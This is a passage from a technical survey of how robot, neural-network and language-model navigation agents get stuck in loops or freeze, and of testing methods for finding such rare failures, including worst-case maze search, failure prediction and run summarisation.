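| Bug2 | The line from start to target, and where it hit the wall | It meets the line at a point closer to the target | 72 |
| I-Bug | Strength of a signal from the target where it hit the wall | The signal has peaked and is stronger than the stored value | 72 |

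Inside the U, every point is at least 20 units from the target, so Com1 cannot leave the wall until it has gone round the outside. Bug1 is slow because it explores the whole obstacle first, but its path is never longer than the direct distance plus 1.5 times the total perimeter of the obstacles it meets. Here the limit is 40 + 1.5 × 66, or 139 units.

McGuire and colleagues tested five Bug algorithms in 200 computer-generated indoor environments, giving them perfect information about position. Com reached the target in about 60% of the environments. Com1, Bug2 and two algorithms that also remember where they hit obstacles reached it in about 90%. The researchers then added errors to Com1's measurement of its distance to the target. When these errors had a standard deviation of 6 metres, Com1's success rate fell to about 60%, the same as Com's. This is good evidence that the stored distance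 had kept Com1 out of loops.

Memory was a disadvantage when the robots had to estimate their position from noisy speed measurements. The performance of Com, which has no memory, declined only gradually as noise increased. At all but the lowest noise level, it did better than the algorithms with memory, because their stored information no longer matched the robot's real position. Noise occasionally helped. In one run, a robot mistook a new place for one it had visited, turned round, and reached the target after a long detour.

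### Can evolution find a better rule?

In *Evolving Indoor Navigational Strategies Using Gated Recurrent Units in NEAT*, Butterworth, Savani and Tuyls (2019) evolved small neural networks to compete with I-Bug in 209 mazes of the same kind. Some networks could acquire gated recurrent units as memory. Each network received short-range obstacle readings and the target's distance and bearing.

I-Bug solved 195 mazes, with paths averaging 2.42 times the shortest possible length. The most successful evolved network that Butterworth and colleagues describe solved 203, with an average of 2.35. Another solved 196 but took shorter paths, with an average of 1.90. Ten of 20 evolutionary runs with memory units available produced a network that beat I-Bug on both measures, compared with 3 of 20 without them.

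The networks' lead in mazes solved is less certain than their lead in path length. The researchers tested up to 240 networks per run on the same 209 mazes and reported the best, so some of the reported scores may be a few mazes too high by chance. Memory also mattered less than one would expect from the Bug algorithms. One network with no hidden units solved 189 mazes, and Butterworth and colleagues conclude that such environments do not require much cognition.

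Memory units made a much larger difference when the researchers removed the bearing and left only the distance to the target. All 10 runs with memory units produced a network that reached the target from every starting heading tested, and none of the 10 runs without them did. A single distance does not show which way to turn, so the robot has to relate changes in distance to its own movements. This test took place in an empty square arena with no inner walls to get stuck on, so it shows that memory can replace a missing sensor but does not show that the networks could escape from a maze without a bearing.

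### A short rule with an unpredictable path

Some simple rules produce paths that don't settle into a loop or become easy to predict. In *Chaotic Transitions in Wall Following Robots*, Bullen and Ranjan (2018) simulated a robot similar to a Braitenberg vehicle. It moves at constant speed and has one forward-facing sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest visible part of the wall. The robot turns right if the wall is closer than a preferred distance and left if it is farther away.

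The robot keeps its distance from a flat wall and goes straight. Bullen and Ranjan replaced the flat wall with square, triangular and sawtooth waves that repeated every 10 units. When the robot had a narrow field of view, its path broadly repeated with the wall. As they widened the view, the path became *chaotic*, meaning that two paths with slightly different starting poses diverge until they no longer resemble each other. Chaos first appeared along the triangular wall when the robot could see about 34 degrees to either side, and along the square wall at 45 degrees.

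The sawtooth wall produced a more gradual change called *period doubling*. The path repeated every wave, then every two waves, then every four, until it no longer repeated. In one exceptional case, the robot travelled backwards along the wall in a series of ellipses.

The repetition argument still holds, but a robot that moves through continuous space may never return to exactly the same pose. An observer with slightly inaccurate measurements can use the rule "stay 3 units from the wall" to predict correctly that the robot will remain in a narrow channel, but cannot predict where in the channel it will be many waves later. The settings at which chaos begins would probably differ for a real robot, because the simulated one could pass through the wall and change its turning rate instantly.

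### Freezing, and how to repair it

If a robot stops in front of an obstacle that never moves, it is in the shortest possible loop, because its next pose is the same as its current one. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. Learned policies can also make a robot *oscillate*, turning left and right repeatedly, as in the corner example.

In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) repaired both freezing and oscillation without retraining. They extended VIPER, a method for copying a policy into a decision tree, by collecting examples from several training scenarios. To fix freezing, their program searched the tree for branches that ended in "stop" and whose conditions described stationary obstacles, then replaced "stop" with a turn. To fix oscillation, they recorded it in simulation, traced it to the responsible parts of the tree, and substituted slower movements.

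| Fault | Nodes in the tree | Nodes changed or added | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 319 | 12 | 100% | 5% |
| Oscillation | 1,429 | 11 | 96% | 6% |

These are large improvements for small edits, but the researchers chose trees with serious faults, and not every tree they made froze. The repair also applies only to the tree, so the robot has to use the tree instead of the original network. Roth and colleagues found that an MSVIPER tree did about as well as the network in an obstacle-avoidance task, earning an average reward of 0.30 per step against the network's 0.29. When the robot had to find and follow a person through a warehouse, the tree earned only 0.19 and the network 0.46. An earlier method, *XAI-N*, had also edited decision trees to reduce oscillation and immobility.

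The corner example shows why such a small edit can be enough. Its rule is a decision tree with one leaf for "turn left" and another for "turn right", and changing the "turn left" leaf to "turn right" removes the loop.

### Loops in language-model agents

Giving language models a written record of everywhere they have been has not always kept them out of loops. In *MazeEval*, Einarsson (2025) tested eight models in July 2025 on mazes from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 cells. At each step, the model received its coordinates, the goal's coordinates, the distance to the wall in each direction, and a full history of its positions. A run ended in failure if the model visited any cell ten times or made 3n² moves in an n-by-n maze.

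Models failed only by reaching the limit on visits, never by running out of moves. Most failed on mazes of about 9 by 9 or larger. The exception was OpenAI's o3, which solved every maze up to 15 by 15 and one 30 by 30 maze, but failed at 40 by 40.

Einarsson attributes the failures to looping, but an agent could also reach the limit of ten visits to a single cell by wandering aimlessly. A run that used all its moves would visit each cell three times on average, and an agent wandering in one part of the maze could easily reach the limit before its moves ran out. In either case, the models had the record they needed and did not use it well.

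Models released since then still get stuck, though often in harder tasks. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), models had to travel from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 revisited pages in more than 60% of the runs inspected. In nearly all of these runs, the models noted the repetition in their written reasoning, but in many they kept alternating between neighbouring pages. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of runs. It succeeded in 10% of those runs and in all of the runs without a revisit. Part of this difference is expected, because an unsuccessful run lasts all 30 steps and so has more opportunities for a revisit.

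Writing notes can help a model use its history. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, tested models on small mazes they could not see, where rivers carried them along and pits moved them elsewhere. The prompt already contained every earlier action and its result. When the models also wrote notes about their progress before each move, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 30% to 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 40% to 70%. Potapov describes the tests without notes as only a few runs. The notes also gave the models more opportunity to reason, as well as a better record. Four smaller models solved none of these mazes even with notes.

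*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) reported results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates. The models had to work out how these objects worked. They saw an image of the whole maze, the three previous images and a list of the keys, doors and switches they had operated, but no full record of their movements. Astra solved 11 mazes and Opus 5.5 solved 7, including some that required more than 75 actions. All their failures ended in a stall.

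The two models got stuck in different ways. In its last 30 steps, Astra typically moved around seven cells it had already visited. Three previous images are too few to show a loop of that length, and the study did not test a longer history. Opus 5.5 repeated actions that had no effect, most often trying to pick up a key from an adjacent cell when it had to be standing on the key. After a few such attempts, the old and new images were identical, and 472 of its 2,599 prompts were exactly the same as the one before. It was then much like a reactive agent that has returned to an earlier pose. A language model usually chooses its output with some randomness, but that helps little if one action has nearly all the probability.

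Thirty-five of the mazes contained a gate that opened only with a switch, and neither model solved any of these mazes. A model that didn't discover what the switch did had no way forward, so it wandered. Poor navigation was not the main cause of these stalls.

### Why behavioural rules leave loops out

Stuck runs are often rare, so a summary of the agent's usual behaviour may leave them out, but they can still take up much of its time. Suppose 95 of 100 runs reach the goal in 200 steps, and the other five get stuck and continue to the limit of 2,100 steps. Those five runs account for 36% of all the steps.

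A plot of the paths can hide that an agent is stuck. An agent that keeps turning in a corner appears as a single point, and one that circles a pillar a hundred times leaves the same ring as one that circles it once. Colouring each place by the time the agent spent there would make both stand out.

If a deterministic agent without memory repeats a pose in an unchanging world, it is trapped in a loop. An observer can find the repeated pose in the recorded path. The agent will fail every time it starts from any pose along that path, so chance affected only where the run began. Without this check, a stuck run is also easy to mistake for bad luck, because starting poses are often random and trapped agents may be counted together with merely slow ones in a table of results. Finding a loop that never occurred in the recorded runs requires a deliberate search.

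A rule can correctly describe every step an agent takes in a loop without showing that the agent is stuck. For example, "follow the wall" accurately describes an agent circling a pillar. To predict that the agent will never leave, the reader has to notice that the wall is the side of a pillar and work out that following it leads the agent in a circle.

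## How are failures found that ordinary runs do not show?

Suppose a delivery robot completes 100 test trips without getting stuck. If each trip independently has a probability p of getting stuck, the chance of 100 clean trips is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. For n clean trips, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

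If the robot makes 1,000 trips a day, a 3% failure rate means it gets stuck 30 times a day. An operator who can accept one failure a day needs about 3,000 test trips without a failure, and one who can accept one failure a month needs about 90,000. A robot that gets stuck once a day on average has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test trips without getting stuck.

The rule of three covers only trips sampled the same way as the test trips. The plotted runs of the labyrinth agent all began in the centre of a room or corridor. If an agent gets stuck only when it starts close to a corner, clean runs from the centre give no evidence about that failure unless their paths pass through the same poses. For a deterministic agent in an unchanging world, 100 runs from the same pose give no more information than one.

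Some failures are too rare for random testing to find. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 random runs, more than the agent had in training. When they used random runs to compare 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell, so they could not choose between those 36.

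### Sorting failures by hand

When a test produces failures, someone can watch them and group similar ones. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) did this in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* for an agent that has 500 steps to find an object, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar simulated house. They labelled the 125 failures in 300 runs by type. For most types they wrote numerical rules, which matched the manual labels more than 80% of the time. The rules use "blocks" of space, which are cubes 2.5 metres on a side.

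| Type | What the agent does | Numerical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Keeps hitting the same piece of debris | More than 50 collisions before it visits two new blocks |
| Loop | Circles the same places or backtracks | More than 250 steps, fewer than 50 collisions, and an expected share of the run in the current block above 15% |
| Detection | Has the object in view but does not notice or reach it | The object fills 2–10% of the view at most |
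| Commitment | Approaches the object but passes it | Within 200 steps, the object fills over 10% of the view and is under 1 metre away |
| Last mile | Gets stuck near the object | Stops under 1 metre away with the object in view |
| Open | Explores an open area with no objects | More than 10 blocks visited and fewer than 10 collisions |
| Explore | Searches steadily without finding the object | No other type applies |

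Circling inside a room counts as a loop. If the 15% threshold applies to an average over all steps, an agent that divides its time equally among blocks meets it with six blocks but not with seven. With larger blocks or a lower threshold, some "explore" failures would count as loops.

The failure types also overlap. A run in which debris traps the agent at the start counts as a "plateau" failure, but the agent might have searched badly even if it had got free. Two other labels cover faults in the simulated houses, such as an object with no valid place for the agent to stop, and it would be a mistake to count those runs against the policy.

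Ye and colleagues took loops as a sign that the agent forgets where it has been. They tried to fix this with an extra training task that required the agent to recall its past actions, but the agent's performance did not change. The task may have trained the wrong kind of memory, or forgetting may not be the cause.

The list of failure types also depends on the agent. A second agent, whose final stage of training rewarded only success, failed in 151 runs, often by giving up early with nothing in its way, which was not a prominent type of failure in the first agent. Even for one agent the list may be incomplete. By the rule of three, a type that never appears among 125 failures could still account for 2.4% of the agent's failures overall.

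### Making a maze worse, one wall at a time

*Worst-case search* looks for surroundings in which the agent does badly, instead of waiting for them to turn up. A simple version works like this:

1. Choose a maze that the agent solves.
2. Make ten copies, each with one wall moved, and discard any copy in which the walls cut off the goal.
3. Run the agent ten times in each copy.
4. Keep the copy with the worst result and return to step 2.
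5. Stop when the agent usually fails or when no change makes it do worse.

Suppose the agent solves the first maze in 60 steps. It also solves all ten altered copies, but one of them takes it 90 steps, so the search continues from that copy. A few rounds later the agent needs 300 steps, and then it starts to fail. The search uses step counts because pass-or-fail results would not show which copy to continue from until the agent first failed.

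The final maze needs a fresh set of runs, because the search selects mazes with low success counts, which may be due to chance. If the agent's true success rate is 90% in all ten copies, there is a 52% chance that at least one copy shows seven or fewer successes out of ten. Repeating the search from several starting mazes also helps, since one search can stop at a maze that no single wall makes worse.

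Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, optimised the structure of first-person 3D mazes to make trained agents fail. The agents matched human performance on average in randomly generated mazes, but the search found surprisingly simple mazes in which they failed to reach the goal. These failures carried over to other agents, including some with very different architectures.

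The transfer of failures between agents suggests that the fault lies partly in something they share, such as the kind of maze they trained on. It also makes the search more useful, because a maze where one agent fails is a good first test for the next. But it weakens any explanation based on a single agent's rule. If an agent that follows walls and one that does not both fail in the same maze, wall-following is probably not the whole reason.

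### Predicting where an agent will fail

Finding failures by altering mazes takes many runs, and most of them end in success. Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed by training a network to predict failure from the starting conditions. Their final agents failed too rarely to supply examples, so they trained the network on data from earlier in the agents' training, when failures were more common. They then drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

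Finding a failure took 33 runs instead of 110,000 for the median humanoid agent, and 5 instead of 1,000 for a simulated racing car. The method assumes that an agent's early failures resemble its late ones. Rerunning the starting conditions that had led to failures in training was less reliable, and it found no failures for one humanoid agent.

This kind of search inflates the failure rate, but weighting can correct for that. If the search tests a start 20 times as often as random sampling would, each failure from that start counts as one-twentieth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could reliably estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 runs, whereas random sampling needed 510,000.

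*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures with a model trained on the recorded steps of an agent's training runs, not just their outcomes. Given a new starting arrangement, the model simulates several possible runs, including the agent's actions, and averages them into a failure score. *DreamTest* then runs only the highest-scoring arrangements in the real simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, its best versions found 29% more new failures than the strongest alternative for a parking agent, 22% more for a humanoid and 79% more for a self-driving car.

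Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier evaluations, which had treated failures recorded during training as failures of the finished agent. When they reran 4,547 parking arrangements with the final agent, it succeeded in 71 that had been recorded as failures and failed in 20 that had been recorded as successes. This lowered the measured failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. A behavioural rule for the finished policy should therefore not include an exception from the training log until the case has been rerun with that policy.

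Finding many failures is less useful if they are all alike. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, searched for arrangements that were both likely to cause failure and different from one another. Their tool found up to 83% more unique failures for a self-driving car, and up to 40% more for a parking agent, than an earlier tool that considered only the likelihood of failure.

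*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that does not use a learned predictor. It tries the hardest tasks first and spreads the remaining tests evenly. If earlier tests lie at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next test goes at 1, the point farthest from any earlier test, and the following one goes at 0.5. The even spread is necessary because an agent can pass a hard task and fail an easier one. The method took less than half the effort of random testing.

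The 2025 and 2026 studies tested driving, parking and balancing, not room navigation. Their methods should transfer, since room navigation also has a layout and a starting pose to vary, but the percentages they reported may not hold there.

### Choosing which runs to watch

A person who wants to understand an agent can't watch thousands of runs, so several methods select a few. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects moments when the agent's choice of action matters most. It measures importance by the gap between the highest and lowest future reward the agent expects from its available actions, much as VIPER weights its training examples.

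In the experiments, HIGHLIGHTS took five clips of 40 steps each from 50 games, and each clip ended ten steps after the important moment. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the summary can also include scenes that are less important but different.

This selection can easily miss a stuck state. Suppose an agent is circling a pillar, and its expected reward is 0.40 for going forward and 0.39 for turning. The importance is 0.01, so the summary will instead show a doorway like the one in the VIPER example, which has an importance of 0.50. If the agent gets stuck turning left and right in front of that doorway, the summary will probably include the moment. But the clip ends ten steps later, so the viewer may see only a brief hesitation.

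Importance also depends on the agent's own estimates of reward, which may be poor in the places where it fails. Some agents make no such estimates. In the labyrinth agent, for example, the programs score its actions, but the scores do not predict reward.

Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS summaries on two groups, of 40 and 48 people, who watched clips of two Pac-Man agents and chose one to play for them. People picked the better agent more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips. Clips from the start of the game were especially misleading, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. People were not reliably more confident when they chose correctly, perhaps because they could not tell what the summary had left out.

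Neither experiment asked anyone to predict a failure, and choosing the better player is a different skill. *HIGHLIGHTS* suggests that future studies measure how well people predict an agent's actions. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, came closer to testing this by asking people to reconstruct a policy from a summary. People generalised from the examples differently in different contexts, and summaries designed for how they generalised could improve their performance. These results concern predicting an agent's behaviour in general, and may not extend to the rare situations in which the agent fails.

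*I Don't Think So* (2021) gives another reason to doubt that highlights reveal weaknesses. Two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in the important states. For example, both may go through doorways correctly while only one gets stuck between them.

*Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that ranks complete runs. It multiplies each state's importance by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, then averages the result over the run. The paper tests the method on runs from throughout the training of a simulated lunar lander. The five highest-ranked runs lasted 319 steps on average and earned a reward of 207. When the runs were ranked by importance alone, the top five all continued to the limit of 1,000 steps and earned 117.

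The older ranking would have been more useful for finding stuck states, although it was not designed for that. The new one places good runs higher, so an agent circling far from its goal should end up near the bottom. Reading the list from the bottom might therefore find such runs, but an agent stuck just outside its goal could still rank high. The study did not include a test with users.

F and colleagues also replayed selected runs, changing one action at a time and then letting the policy continue, to check whether the agent had chosen the best path. Replaying a stuck run in the same way could show which single action would have freed the agent, or that no single change keeps it out of the loop for long.

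Selecting unusual runs can also miss failures. *CCPT* (Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues, 2022) looks for faults in video games by flagging runs that differ from an expert player's. It keeps only runs that reach the goal, which makes sense for finding a missing wall but excludes every stuck run. Sorting the runs by length and checking the longest for repeated poses is a simpler way to find stuck states.

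### What a failure should change in the rule

Some failures are consistent with the rule, such as when a wall-follower keeps circling a pillar. The rule can then stay as it is, with a note that the agent does not leave free-standing obstacles.

If the agent departs from the rule under a condition that an observer can recognise in advance, the rule needs another clause. Suppose a search finds 20 rooms in which a wall-following agent stops and turns back and forth, and most of them contain a narrow alcove. The observer can write the clause from ten of the rooms and test it on the other ten. The test should also include rooms with narrow alcoves that the search did not select, because the search kept only rooms where the agent did badly, and the agent may get out of most alcoves without trouble.

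Some failures can't be summarised in a clause. Lin and colleagues found that failures tend to form either continuous blocks or isolated points in the space of possible tests. A block has a boundary that a clause can describe, such as "alcoves less than a metre wide". Isolated points may have nothing in common, and a clause for each would only list past failures. In that case, it is better to limit the rule to the kinds of room where it has been tested and give the failure rate there.

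An observer should drop a rule as an explanation if the agent fails where the rule predicts success and no simple condition accounts for the difference. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, examined a network that seemed to solve mazes by filling in dead ends until only the route remained. It succeeded in mazes without loops and failed in mazes with them, as that method would. But it also failed when the starting point was not a dead end, where that method would still work. The rule may still predict the network's results in mazes that start at a dead end, but it does not correctly describe how the network solves them.
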